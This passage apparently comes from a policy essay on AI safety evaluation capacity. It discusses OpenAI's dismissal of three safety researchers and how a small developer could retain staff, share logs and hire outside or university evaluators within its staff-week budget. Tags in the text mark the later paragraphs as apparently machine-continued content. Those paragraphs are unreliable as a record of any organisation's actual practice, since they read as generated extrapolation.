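When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, it lost a co-leader of its safety case programme, METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation and a researcher who worked on alignment evaluations, as Korbak and colleagues describe. OpenAI has other safety staff who can take over at least some of that work. A small developer that lost one person might have to stop testing in an area until it found a replacement, so retaining staff matters far more there than rotating them.

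The three can still read one another's reports and keep a log. They will need outsiders for repeated evaluations. A small developer could offer an outside biologist a narrower version of the access OpenAI agreed to give its embedded evaluators, limited to one evaluation a year.

If each member of staff spent a week helping an outsider repeat one evaluation, and an hour a week on the log, this would take about six of the team's 132 staff-weeks, and the developer would also have to pay the outsiders' fees. Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist, so a small developer may have trouble booking one before a launch. It could instead pay a university virologist a retainer and have its own test engineer run the software for her.
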